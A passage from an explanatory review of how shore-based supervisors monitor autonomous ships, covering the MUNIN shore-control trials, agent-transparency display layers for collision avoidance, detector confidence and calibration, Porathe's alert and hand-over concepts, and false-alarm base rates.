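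Endsley's book *Designing for Situation Awareness* sets out eight principles for turning such an analysis into a display. Three follow almost directly from the table. Designers should group information by goal rather than by sensor, show level 2 information directly (for instance, by marking the predicted clearance against the limit), and help with projection, as the countdown does.

The display should keep an overview of all the goals visible, because a supervisor absorbed in watching the ferry can miss falling oil pressure. It should let an urgent event interrupt the current task. It should also emphasise the cues experts use to recognise a type of situation, such as a bearing that stays constant while the distance shrinks. It should present information to several senses, since people can listen while they look. The last principle is to filter information cautiously, because a supervisor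 who sees only the present engine temperature can't tell that it has climbed for an hour.

The analysis can miss part of ship sense because interviews bring out what navigators can put into words, and Ottesen notes that people aboard collect some information unconsciously. A navigator who has always heard the engine may never think to list its sound as something he needs. Watching people work without it, as MUNIN did, is one way to find out whether they need it.

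### The MUNIN workstation

Porathe (2014), in *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, gives the project's budget as 3.8 million euros, shared among seven partners. The project's test ship was a simulated bulk carrier, 200 metres long and able to carry about 57,000 tonnes.

Each operator monitored six ships from one workstation, with a dashboard for each ship in the middle. The dashboards were surrounded by an electronic sea chart, a weather chart and a conning display, the instrument panel that a ship handler uses for steering.

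Each ship's dashboard had nine panels, each covering one category of information, such as sailing. Every panel had a coloured flag, so the desk showed 54 flags when all six ships were under way. Green meant normal, yellow meant that something needed attention but perhaps no immediate action, and red meant a critical situation. A flag turned yellow or red when a value crossed a preset threshold and the automation aboard couldn't correct it. The operator could then open deeper layers of the panel to find the cause.

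Circles beside each dashboard showed the ship's mode, such as autonomous operation, remote control or fail-to-safe. This information matters because a ship holding a steady course looks the same whether software or a person is steering it.

MUNIN's chart showed a box, the "safe haven", around the place where each ship should be according to its voyage plan. It also showed the ship's turning limits at the scale of the chart, and a timeline listed upcoming tasks. Ottesen praises these features because the operator can compare a ship with its plan at a glance instead of working out distances on a chart whose scale keeps changing. He objects to the green flags because they use a conspicuous colour to mark places that need no attention.

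The operator had a fuller picture of the ships than of their surroundings. The operator always had a summary of every ship's condition, but knew the surrounding water mainly through charts and instruments.

### Five people, five scenarios

Man and colleagues tried out the centre over two days with four master mariners and a ship engineer. The five participants had spent 3 to 18 years at sea, and each had about an hour of individual instruction and practice. The mariners took turns as operator and captain, while the engineer handled the technical problems.

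Two scenarios began with an engine fault and a yellow flag. In the third, a nearby ship broke the COLREGs and the operator received a red flag. In the fourth, heavy weather raised a yellow flag, which turned red as the software for routing the ship around the weather failed. In the last, the participants had to manoeuvre a ship through a channel to its anchorage and hand it over to a crew coming aboard. The researchers filmed the sessions, asked the participants to think aloud and interviewed them after each scenario.

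Some problems arose before the operator knew anything was wrong. Sometimes the system failed to raise an alarm when it should have, or the flag changed colour and the operator almost overlooked it. "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it," one participant said. The video showed another operator missing an alarm while handling several tasks.

People who noticed the flag could not tell how serious the problem was. They had no waves to feel and no engine to hear, so they asked for cameras and sound from the ship to check what the screens showed. The flag also did not show how fast the problem was getting worse, and one participant recalled feeling no urgency until events were already moving quickly. Some alarms came too late because their thresholds were badly chosen. The centre's staffing plan caused further delay, since an operator had to call for help and then explain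 everything to a captain who had not been following the situation.

Man and colleagues connect much of this to the loss of ship sense. An officer of the watch can follow a situation as it develops, while the operators ashore began to understand it only after the alarm. They concluded that a shore centre should not mimic a ship's bridge. Its alarms should come earlier than those aboard and show which way a problem is heading, because people ashore need extra time to understand it. They also recommended more pictures and sound, and perhaps vibrating equipment, to keep operators engaged.

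The trials suggest that this display fell short, but they are weaker evidence that a richer one would succeed. The researchers did not compare the participants with people facing the same events aboard a ship, or test a version with the cameras and sound that participants wanted. Some of the software was also unfinished. A badly set threshold would delay a warning on a ship's bridge too, so the loss of ship sense cannot explain every late reaction. MUNIN's *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (2015) was more favourable, calling the project's tests of the centre "mostly successful", but it acknowledged that the tests of remote manoeuvring support were not.

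Adding a camera is unlikely to be enough. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later study by Man's group (2018), in which people monitored six cargo ships remotely. Using electronic charts, radar and closed-circuit television ashore without adapting them reduced awareness, slowed decisions and made people more likely to accept what the automation did. Crews on board could check the same equipment against their own senses.

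### A cockpit built for presence

Alexey Gusev and colleagues at NTNU have taken the idea of presence much further. Their Prometheus workstation began as a single screen in a van. Over seven rounds of design, it became a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, sound that comes from the appropriate direction, and feedback the operator can feel. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires the same 225-degree arc of view from the conning position of a large ship. The team revised the design using comments from operators, usability tests and biometric measurements, and tried it with milliAmpere1, a small autonomous ferry.

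The team presented the work at a 2025 conference. Ocean Autonomy Cluster, a Norwegian industry network, reports in a news item that the panoramic view, directional sound, feedback and control logic "substantially improved operator situational awareness", reduced mental load and made operation more efficient. The item gives no scores, number of participants or details of a comparison display, so readers can't judge how large the gains were, or whether the panorama, the sound or the easier controls produced them. The seven rounds of revision are a good reason to expect a usable workstation, but they don't show how much it improves awareness.

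The title of the team's paper describes a workstation for teleoperated vessels, although the wider project is meant to serve both direct control and supervision. An improvement in remote steering may not carry over to monitoring, because people who are steering have to keep looking at the scene, while a supervisor whose ship steers itself does not.

A realistic camera view also doesn't show who is steering, because the water looks the same either way. Andreas Gudahl Tufte, a member of the team, works on shared control, in which the automation steadies and guides the vessel while the operator keeps authority. Under shared control, the display therefore needs a separate, conspicuous sign of the current mode and of who has authority to change course, as MUNIN tried to provide with its circles.

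*Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) describes a robot that a person operates from another room. The team first gave the operator four medium-sized screens, one for each camera angle, but noticed that this increased mental workload and that the operator preferred to watch just one. It then switched to a single 72-inch main screen with a wide monitor below, which showed a 180-degree view joined together from three cameras. Sound and touch were very helpful in a task where the operator's view was blocked. These are the team's observations rather than a controlled comparison, but they favour one joined picture over several separate ones.

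### Whether more information helps

A supervisor can have too much to look at. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* lists fatigue from monitoring many screens and floods of alarms among the problems facing future ferry supervisors. Endsley's obstacles to awareness include data overload and attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one thing for too long and misses the rest. A fuller picture that causes either problem could weaken the awareness it is meant to preserve.

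*Advancing maritime technology* tested a related question in engine-room monitoring, and its result did not fit this objection. Sixteen marine engineers looked for faults using two displays. Both grouped the readings by what they helped the engineer understand, such as whether an air cooler was working properly. One display showed every reading. The other showed only those rated important in earlier research, and the engineer had to click to see the rest. Each fault affected at least one reading that was always visible on both displays, so nobody needed to click to find it.

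Every engineer completed four runs of nine and a half minutes, each with two faults. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT questions and a short form of SART, and recorded how quickly the engineers named an abnormal reading. In the two easier runs, neither display had a significant advantage in awareness, speed or detection. In the two harder runs, the engineers understood the state of the engine room better with the full display (p = 0.013) and found the task less demanding (p = 0.014). They also detected a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter more often and more quickly with it.

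The researchers attribute this result to the clicking needed to open the extra readings. They had expected engineers to open them occasionally, when the main readings were unclear, but most did so continually, which added work and kept their attention near the mouse cursor. All of the engineers looked at the affected readings at least once while a fault was developing, but some still did not realise that the values had changed, a failure psychologists call change blindness.

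In the easier runs, however, engineers using the full display were more often wrong about the values they had seen, although they could still tell that something had changed. Nine of the sixteen said afterwards that the amount of information was about right, and only one complained of overload.

The study is small, and some of its results are fragile. It compared four faults on each measure of detection, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Only the faster response to the blocked filter meets that standard (p = 0.003). The runs were also short, and the engineers knew they were supposed to call out abnormal readings. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well engineers would detect faults in the sixth hour of a quiet watch, but it gives designers a reason not to put useful information behind a click merely to tidy the screen.

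Defenders of the continuous picture can accept all this, because Endsley's principles do not require a display to show everything. They would avoid overload by selecting information according to the supervisor's goals, keeping what each decision requires in plain view and leaving out readings that are relevant to none. The ferry's display would show the clearance and the minutes left to turn, but it can omit the cargo temperature.

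Selecting information by a list of goals and decisions has a drawback, especially for remote supervision, because no list covers the unforeseen hazards that BOAUT left to the supervisor. A display that follows the list more strictly is less like an open view of the water, which might reveal something the list omits.

Yang (2026), in *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, proposes a compromise for ferries in Gothenburg. One main screen shows the fleet and which events have priority, and another helps the operator diagnose a selected event and respond to it. Separate 24-inch screens without controls keep each vessel in view, but Yang rejects reproducing a ship's bridge on screens. Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype and found its overall logic understandable. Yang leaves simulator tests with operators for later work.

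## Second approach: show what the automation perceives, why it acts and what it will do next

A camera view does not show a ship's plan. Suppose the autonomous ship nearing the harbour turns 40 degrees to starboard. It may be giving way to the ferry, or it may be avoiding a patch of spray that its software has classed as a boat, and the two turns look the same on camera. Designers who rely on transparency argue that a supervisor can judge a manoeuvre only by seeing what the ship has detected and why it is turning. Otherwise the supervisor has to trust the ship or work out the whole encounter alone, which takes almost as much effort as navigating.

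*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of a highly automated car that suddenly tells its driver to move into the opposite lane. Most people would refuse because they would not understand why, which could be a mistake if the car has detected a real obstacle. A ship's supervisor can also make the reverse mistake and accept a bad manoeuvre because the display shows no reason to object.

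### The SAT model

Jessie Chen and her colleagues published a model in 2014 that sets out what such a display should contain. They called it Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe three levels of information:

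- SAT 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- SAT 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
- SAT 3 covers its predictions, their likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in all of these.

The levels correspond to Endsley's. SAT 1 helps a person perceive what the agent is doing, SAT 2 helps them understand it, and SAT 3 helps them project what will follow. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as independent because those levels describe what a display provides. For example, a designer could show where the ship will be in ten minutes without showing why it is going there.

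All three levels describe the agent, so a supervisor still needs a picture of the traffic. Someone could know the ship's plan exactly and still miss a ferry that makes the plan dangerous.

One of the robots in Chen and colleagues' research carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Its display uses icons to show its plan, the main reason for its current action (such as saving time), and the expected result. One version also draws a halo around an object to show uncertainty about it.

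Seeing the automation's constraints matters most when the supervisor knows that one of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that plans around three constraints while its supervisor has information showing that the third no longer matters. Without an explanation, the supervisor would not realise that a better plan was possible. The ship in the BOAUT trials similarly detoured around a restricted area that had expired. If the display shows that the restricted area is the reason for the detour, the supervisor can check in seconds whether the restriction still applies.

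The supervisor then needs some way to tell the ship to ignore the area. Chen and colleagues extended their model for this reason, so that information also passes from the person to the agent. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, likewise notes that transparency has little effect if the person has no means of control (*Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, slides for a Norwegian human-factors forum, 2023).

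### From navigators' decisions to display layers

Van de Merwe and his colleagues identified which facts about a collision a navigator needs when supervising software that avoids collisions. The SAT model does not specify these facts. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes a goal-directed task analysis based on the COLREGs and on observing and interviewing 11 navigators at work. The researchers first described how navigators avoid collisions themselves, then worked out what navigators would need to know if they only supervised software doing the job.

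The resulting list was too long for one screen. The researchers organised it using Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages of automation, this time to decide what to disclose rather than what to automate. For collision avoidance, detection produces a set of objects, analysis produces an assessment of the risks, planning produces intended actions, and control carries them out.

Software works from detection to action. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) propose showing the supervisor this information in reverse order. They reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the ship can avoid the collision at all, and only then how it reached its decision. Their minimum display therefore shows the decision and the planned action. A second layer adds the analysis, and a third adds the detected objects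 and the state of the sensors. Control has no layer of its own because it involves no further reasoning.

According to the thesis, five navigators helped develop the display. One with a navy certificate created traffic situations in a simulator, and two others checked whether these were realistic. In another workshop, two navigators looked at five of the situations with the layers added. The researchers asked them to say aloud how they thought the system would resolve each one, not what they would have done themselves. This is a sensible way to find confusing symbols, but two people are too few to show that most navigators would read the display correctly.

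The final set had 70 situations, which varied in the type of encounter, the amount of traffic, the distance to land and the room to manoeuvre. None included bad weather or a technical failure, and the ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time. The set is therefore better suited to testing whether people understand a working system than whether they would notice a broken one.

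### A crossing worked through

An example of a crossing shows what the layers have to convey. The ferry is again 3 nautical miles east and 3 nautical miles north of the autonomous ship and heading west at 10 knots. This time the autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots instead of 10.

Let r be the ferry's position relative to the ship, and v its velocity relative to the ship. If neither vessel changes course or speed, the ferry's relative position after a time t is r + vt. The square of its distance is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², which is smallest when

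t = −(r·v)/|v|².

The closest point of approach is the distance at that time:

d = |r + vt|.

A negative t means that the vessels are already moving apart.

With east first and north second, r is (3, 3). The ferry's velocity is (−10, 0) and the ship's is (0, 12), so v is (−10, −12). Then r·v = −66 and |v|² = 244, so t is 0.27 hours, or about 16 minutes. At that time the ferry will be 0.30 miles east and 0.25 miles south of the ship, or about 0.38 miles away. The autonomous ship would cross just ahead of the ferry.

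If the mission limits require half a mile of clearance, the ship has to act. A 40-degree turn to starboard changes its velocity to about (7.7, 9.2) and v to (−17.7, −9.2). The ship then passes behind the ferry and is closest to it after about 12 minutes, at 1.28 miles. These figures ignore the time the ship takes to turn.

A smaller turn in the same direction could be worse than none. After a 10-degree turn to starboard, the closest approach would be about 0.05 miles, less than 100 metres. Without a turn, the ship would pass ahead of the ferry, and a slight turn towards the ferry's side uses up that lead without taking the ship behind it. A display that only reported "turning to starboard to give way" would make this plan look correct.

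A manoeuvre can also be wrong even when the passing distance looks acceptable. A 20-degree turn to port would give a clearance of 1.27 miles, almost the same as that from the 40-degree turn to starboard. But it would take the ship across the ferry's bow, and under the COLREGs a ship giving way to a crossing vessel must avoid passing ahead of it if circumstances allow. The supervisor therefore needs to see the rule and the track as well as the distance.

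### What each layer draws, and which error it reveals

Van de Merwe and colleagues drew their layers on a radar picture of two ships meeting head-on. The table uses the same symbols for the crossing with the ferry.

| Layer | What it adds to the radar picture | What the supervisor would see in the crossing | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, the letters GW if the ship will give way, and the current and next course and speed | GW, and a track that bends 40 degrees to starboard | A wrong plan |
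| Analysis | Red for the ship with the highest risk, orange for others that affect the manoeuvre, labels for the type of vessel and encounter, and a marker around the ship showing where it can manoeuvre | The ferry in red with a label for a crossing, and a closest approach of 0.38 miles in the table beside the radar | A wrong rule |
| Acquisition | A green circle and an initial classification for every detected object, and the status of the sensors | A circle around the ferry and around every other object the software is tracking | A missed object, if another source shows it |

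The 10-degree turn is a wrong plan. The decision layer would show the error, since the three steps cover 18 minutes and the closest approach comes after 15 minutes. The supervisor would still have to compare the ship's track with the ferry's future position, so displaying the predicted clearance next to the track would help.

Suppose the software applies the wrong rule because it misjudges the ferry's course and classes the ferry as overtaking. An overtaking vessel has to keep clear, so the autonomous ship would hold its course. The decision layer would show a straight track, which an experienced navigator might object to at once. The analysis layer would show the reason, with an overtaking label next to a ferry that is plainly crossing. The supervisor would then know that the ship is likely to hold its course and that waiting for a late turn is unwise.

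A missed object is harder to find. Suppose a kayak lies on the new track and the software has not detected it. The decision layer would show the track as clear, and the analysis layer would correctly describe the encounter with the ferry. The acquisition layer would have no circle at the kayak's position, so that spot would look the same as open water. The layers are drawn over a radar picture, so the supervisor might notice an echo without a circle. If the kayak returned no echo, only a camera or a report from somebody nearby would reveal it.

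The order of the layers makes this worse. Van de Merwe and colleagues put the detected objects in the third and last layer to avoid overloading the supervisor, but a supervisor who is content with the plan has no reason to open that layer. If the system misses a kayak, its plan still looks as sound as any other, just as the calculation did when the system mistook the ferry for a buoy. If designers want transparency to reveal errors of perception, they need to keep some of the third layer always visible.

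### Why this manoeuvre and not another

The layers describe the manoeuvre the system chose, but supervisors often have a different one in mind. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) build explanations that compare the two. They use "transparency" only for showing what a system perceives and does, and "explainability" for showing its objectives. Van de Merwe and many others use "transparency" for both.

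The planner that Jose and colleagues explain tries out changes of speed and course in simulation and repeats the process every five seconds. Each candidate track τ gets a total cost, which is the sum of seven separate costs:

φ(τ) = f₁(τ) + f₂(τ) + … + f₇(τ).

One of these represents the risk of collision, two cover compliance with the COLREGs and transitions in the ship's behaviour, and the other four penalise departures from the planned or previous speed and course. The planner picks τ*, the track with the lowest total.

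To explain why it chose track τ* over an alternative τ′, the software finds the cost term f with the largest difference f(τ′) − f(τ*). This number would mean little to a navigator, so the display instead shows something familiar, such as the closest approach in metres or the number of a COLREG rule. The software compares the chosen track with staying on the planned route and with the best track of another kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed.

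In the crossing, the reason shown in the comparison with the planned route would probably be the clearance, 1.28 miles instead of 0.38. In the comparison with the 20-degree turn to port, the reason would probably be the rule, because the clearances are almost equal. The supervisor would learn that the automation rejected the port turn because of the rule, not the distance.

The software simulates the encounter in advance to find the point at which the planner will first leave its planned course or speed. It then shows the supervisor the comparison early enough for them to approve the manoeuvre or take over. Four experienced officers tried the display, and their responses suggest that it helps people understand the planner's objectives but can add to their workload.

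An explanation of this kind has the advantage of using the same costs that determined the choice, but it is one-sided. It includes only the costs on which the chosen track did better, so it leaves out the advantages of the alternative, which a supervisor who has to catch bad manoeuvres would also want to know. The costs also depend on the planner's data about the traffic, and in the study this data included the exact position of every vessel. If there were an undetected kayak on the track, the explanation would accurately describe how the planner made its choice and still support a dangerous turn.

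Citing a rule can also make a decision look more certain than it is. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares point out in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that the COLREGs don't give a number for terms such as "safe distance". Some of the research they review addresses this with fuzzy logic, which expresses how far a vague term applies as a number between 0 and 1. A display can then show which rule the software applied and a score for how well the manoeuvre complies. The score is useful for comparing manoeuvres, but it depends on distances that somebody chose, so supervisors should be able to find out what those distances are.

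### How much to show, and when

Navigators do not need every layer all the time. In Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues' *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2024), navigators preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen, but adding layers did not improve every level of awareness. Jose and colleagues suggest offering explanations on request or only in certain situations.

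Zhang and colleagues propose that software choose which explanation to show. It would estimate the supervisor's state from signs such as slow responses, a high workload and recent interventions, and combine this estimate with the traffic, visibility, data link quality and sensor confidence. It would then select an overview, a rationale, a statement of uncertainty, a set of alternatives or an explanation for an emergency takeover. A supervisor with three minutes left before a collision would get a short list of actions rather than an explanation of the COLREGs.

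The framework draws on 100 earlier studies, but its authors have not tried it with operators. It can also mislead supervisors. If the display leaves out an uncertainty warning because the supervisor seems busy, the supervisor can't tell whether the system is certain or the warning was hidden. A safer version might vary the amount of explanation but always show the ship's plan, the state of its sensors and the age of its data in the same places.

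### When the software has learned instead of following written rules

The layers and the comparisons both work only if the software has reasons a display can show, as a planner that adds up seven named costs does. Many autonomous ships will also use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules. An object detector, for instance, learns from labelled images to draw a box around each vessel and attach a confidence value to it. A planner trained by trial and error in a simulator may output a change of course without any list of costs to explain it.

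Training produces a large set of interconnected numbers, none of which stands for "ferry" or "give way". Zhang and colleagues warn that people ashore and on nearby ships will find such a model hard to understand or predict, and that incomplete or skewed training data can bias it.

Engineers can still generate explanations by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the result, fitting a simpler model that usually gives the same answers, or having a language model explain the decision in a sentence. But each of these is a separate computation from the one that made the decision, so the explanation can be plausible and wrong. Because ships in that position usually turn to give way to the ferry, a language model may give that as the reason for the turn when the planner was responding to glare on the water.

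Even a correct detection can rest on the wrong evidence. *Hull First, Wake Second* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that rely on a ship's wake, which is often longer and easier to see than its hull. A supervisor who saw a box around the hull would naturally assume that the software had recognised the hull. The error would show only when the ship slowed or stopped and its wake faded.

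They assembled about 10,000 images from three public collections, many taken from the air, and marked the hulls and wakes. They scored each detector by average precision, which rewards finding vessels and penalises false detections. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, scored 54.6 overall but 43.2 on vessels with little or no wake. The other seven existing models they tested also scored at least 10 points lower on those vessels than they did overall.

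Vessels without wakes might be harder to detect for other reasons, such as their size, so the researchers also weakened the evidence from the wake and measured the change in confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Faster R-CNN's confidence fell by an average of 0.23. The confidence of their own detector, which they trained to prioritize the hull, fell by 0.13, and the detector scored 54.6 on vessels with little or no wake. Since they designed both the detector and the test, its advantage needs independent confirmation. Engineers can also use this method beyond ship detection, checking an explanation before a ship sails by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the result changes, although a supervisor on watch can't do this.

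### What a confidence value leaves out

A display could at least show how confident the software is, as SAT 3 recommends. The confidence value helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 detections marked 90% are correct. If only 70 were correct, a supervisor who trusted the display would be wrong three times as often as expected. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that the confidence values of neural networks are often miscalibrated.

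Engineers can adjust confidence values after training to match the observed accuracy, but the adjustment may not hold when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews research on this in road vehicles. In one study, recalibration made confidence values more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather. In another, a detector trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on a different one failed mainly by missing objects.

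Misses are a particular problem because engineers discard every detection that scores below a set threshold. Otherwise, waves and reflections would fill the screen. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a kayak scores 0.7 on a clear day. In fog its score falls to 0.45, and the kayak disappears from the display. The supervisor sees open water with no confidence value, rather than a kayak marked 45%. The studies in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* set their thresholds using data like the training data, so there is no guarantee of how many objects a detector will miss in other conditions.

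A lower threshold would keep the kayak on the screen but also show many more false detections. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* instead aims to estimate how likely it is that an area is empty, because ordinary detectors give no measure of uncertainty for areas where they have found nothing. A ship's display could use such an estimate to shade the parts of the planned track where fog or glare has made the sensors unreliable. The supervisor would then have a reason to slow down or check the camera before the ship turned, even if no object was marked ahead.

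## Third approach: alert the supervisor only when needed, and restore awareness quickly

Shading a doubtful stretch of the track helps only if somebody is looking at the screen, and designers who take the third approach doubt that anybody will be. An ocean passage can go for days without incident, and people who monitor reliable equipment start to think about other things. These designers therefore concentrate on the minutes after an alert, when a supervisor who knows almost nothing about the ship's situation has to understand it well enough to make a decision.

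This approach suits ships better than cars because ships usually allow more time to respond. *Who will be first* (Rodseth, 2022) gives rough figures: a car detects obstacles at 50 metres and its driver reacts in 2 seconds, while the figures for a ship are 6,000 metres and 12 minutes. A ship covers 6,000 metres in 12 minutes at about 16 knots, so two ships meeting head-on at that speed would have only six minutes. Estimates of how long people need to regain awareness run from about 20 seconds to several minutes, so whether they have enough time may depend on how early the alert comes. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjortoft and Rodseth, 2020) makes it a design requirement that the interface give people enough time to understand the situation before they act.

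### A control room that may be empty

Thomas Porathe, who led the design of MUNIN's shore centre, has taken the argument furthest. The shipping magazine Hansa published excerpts from his conference paper, *No-one in control* (2021). He expects that once the automation is mature, boredom will be a greater risk than overload, and overload will come suddenly when an alarm sounds. Porathe frames the dispute over hand-over time as a choice between six seconds and six minutes. Engineers want a quick hand-over so that a person can solve whatever the software can't, while human-factors specialists want that person to have time to catch up.

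Porathe then considers what happens if nobody is available. The operator may be busy with another ship, or the link may fail just when the ship needs help. He concludes that designers must always assume the control room could be unmanned, so the ship needs a fallback for every situation.

This is an assumption for designing the ship rather than a staffing plan. But if a ship met it, a centre could leave its desks empty between alerts and keep operators on call. That would be hard to reconcile with Porathe's description of the centre as being in "constant control", with the operator legally the captain. It would also mean that nobody was there to notice a problem the ship had not reported.

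### A display for catching up

Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposes a "quickly getting into the loop display", which opens by itself when the ship raises an alert. It has to show the present situation without unnecessary detail, how the software interprets that situation, and what the software intends to do. It also has to give the operator a simple way to override the software. The display is meant for decisions about the next 1 to 10 minutes, and Porathe leaves split-second decisions to the software.

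Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, sketches a hand-over in which another vessel approaches from the port side. Under the COLREGs that vessel should give way, but it has shown no sign of doing so. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, uses the same sketch and adds a way of taking control. Together they give this sequence:

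1. A chime sounds and the display opens with an orange border, which marks a warning. Yellow would mark information and red an alarm. An icon shows the other vessel's type, size and angle as an officer would see them from the bridge.
2. The display gives the reason for the alert. Rule 17 normally requires the autonomous ship to keep its course and speed, but allows it to act once the other vessel is clearly failing to give way. A map shows the encounter, and a weather symbol shows whether visibility is poor enough for a different rule to apply.
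3. A countdown shows 36 seconds until the ship carries out its plan, a round turn to starboard.
4. The operator can let the countdown run, order the turn immediately, or click on an alternative route.
5. To take control, the operator presses a button on top of the joystick, which suspends automatic operation. Turning the stick then changes the heading. Until somebody presses the button, the automation stays in control.
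6. If nobody answers, the ship turns when the countdown reaches zero. It does the same if the link has failed.

The automation keeps control until an operator accepts it. Porathe contrasts this with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation suddenly handed control of a fully automatic flight to a relatively inexperienced pilot. Porathe also doubts that operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand. He would rather have them set a heading and speed, or drag points on the planned route, and use the joystick only in emergencies.

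The 36 seconds in the sketch is shorter than the 1 to 10 minutes Porathe intends the display for. A supervisor who has just been watching another ship could probably approve or veto the turn in 36 seconds, but could hardly check whether the software has assessed the encounter correctly.

As a remedy, he proposes giving each operator a readiness level, which indicates to the ship how long that person may need to respond. When the ship and the ferry are 18 minutes from colliding, the ship has just under 10 minutes left to start a 30-degree turn. If the operator needs five minutes to catch up and one to decide, the alert has to go out in the first four minutes. It could come later for an operator already watching the encounter. Centres could then schedule people for different levels during a shift, mixing port entries with quiet ocean passages.

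The display depends on the software to diagnose the problem correctly, and changing the layout cannot remove this weakness. If the software does not recognise a problem, the display never opens, and if the software misdiagnoses it, the operator loses time reading irrelevant information. The proposals are also design concepts with no results from user tests. Porathe based the first paper on desk research because of the pandemic and left testing of the 2022 prototype to later studies.

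### A copy of the ship's decision system ashore

An operator who loses the link to a ship also loses its camera and radar feeds. Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's decision system in the centre. While the link works, both systems receive the same data, so they should reach the same decisions. When the link fails, the copy keeps running and shows what the ship will probably do next. The copy can still use AIS reports from shore stations, and software can replace the camera view with a virtual one built from maps and models of the ships.

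The simulated copy becomes less accurate the longer the link is down, because the ship keeps receiving information that the centre lacks. Suppose the ship's camera detects a kayak just after the link fails, and the ship turns 30 degrees to avoid it. The copy doesn't include the kayak, so it continues straight ahead. At 10 knots, the simulated ship would be nearly 500 metres from the real one after three minutes. Shore radar could reveal the difference if the ship is near enough to land.

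A simulated picture can mislead an operator more than a frozen one because it keeps moving. Porathe's display would show a "communication outage" message when the centre switches to the copy. Disabling the controls would also help because, as Hansa notes, commands given during the gap will not reach the ship. The copy is best suited to short gaps, after which the operator can resume supervision without starting again.

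### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when the events it looks for are rare. As an invented example, suppose a ship has 2,000 encounters with other vessels and only 4 of them need a human. The detector catches 95% of those 4 and wrongly raises an alert in 2% of the other 1,996. It therefore produces about 4 true alerts and 40 false ones. If p is the share of encounters that need a human, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

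ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Here only about 9% of alerts are real, so an operator who assumed every alert was false would be right ten times out of eleven. BOAUT's participants already tended to find mundane explanations for real warnings, and so many false alerts would give them good reason to do so.

The table extends the example to 20,000 encounters, 40 of which need a human. The stricter threshold detects 85% of these and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The second check uses separate evidence and lets through 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones.

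| Design | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 38 | 399 | 2 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold | 34 | 200 | 6 | 15% |
| Original detector with a second check | 36 | 40 | 4 | 47% |

The stricter threshold halves the false alerts but triples the missed events, and most alerts are still false. The second check does much better because it adds information. That benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes.

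Ranking alerts by urgency helps when several arrive together, but it doesn't reduce the number the operator has to deal with. The ranking is also useful only if the software rates urgency correctly, and it may put an unfamiliar hazard at the bottom of the list.

Grouping related alerts can reduce interruptions and reveal a pattern. Porathe describes the cruise ship Viking Sky, whose four diesel generators produced 18 low-oil alarms during one morning in March 2019. The crew acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down in a storm off Norway, with 1,373 people aboard. A single message showing that the same alarm kept returning on all four generators might have prompted someone to check the oil levels while the ship was in safer water. However, an operator may miss a new fault if it is added to a group they have already dismissed.

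### The dilemma of management by exception

Counting true and false alerts assumes that someone can tell which encounters need a human. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods showed how hard that judgment can be. They studied plans for air traffic control based on management by exception, in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

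Dekker and Woods distinguish between an anomaly, where events depart from what people expect, and an exception, where whoever is handling the events may not cope. A ferry on a collision course is an anomaly for an autonomous ship, and it becomes an exception if the ship has no adequate plan for avoiding it. Software can easily calculate the closest point of approach, but assessing whether its own response will work is much harder.

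The researchers gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a static radar picture of future traffic, gave them mock handbook pages with the new rules, then introduced a fault. In the incident the paper describes, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic had just reported that it was starting to climb when it lost its radio and altitude reporting, so nobody knew its height or where it would go.

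One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". They considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, but this would have flooded the controllers with messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed together. A general warning would have helped little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

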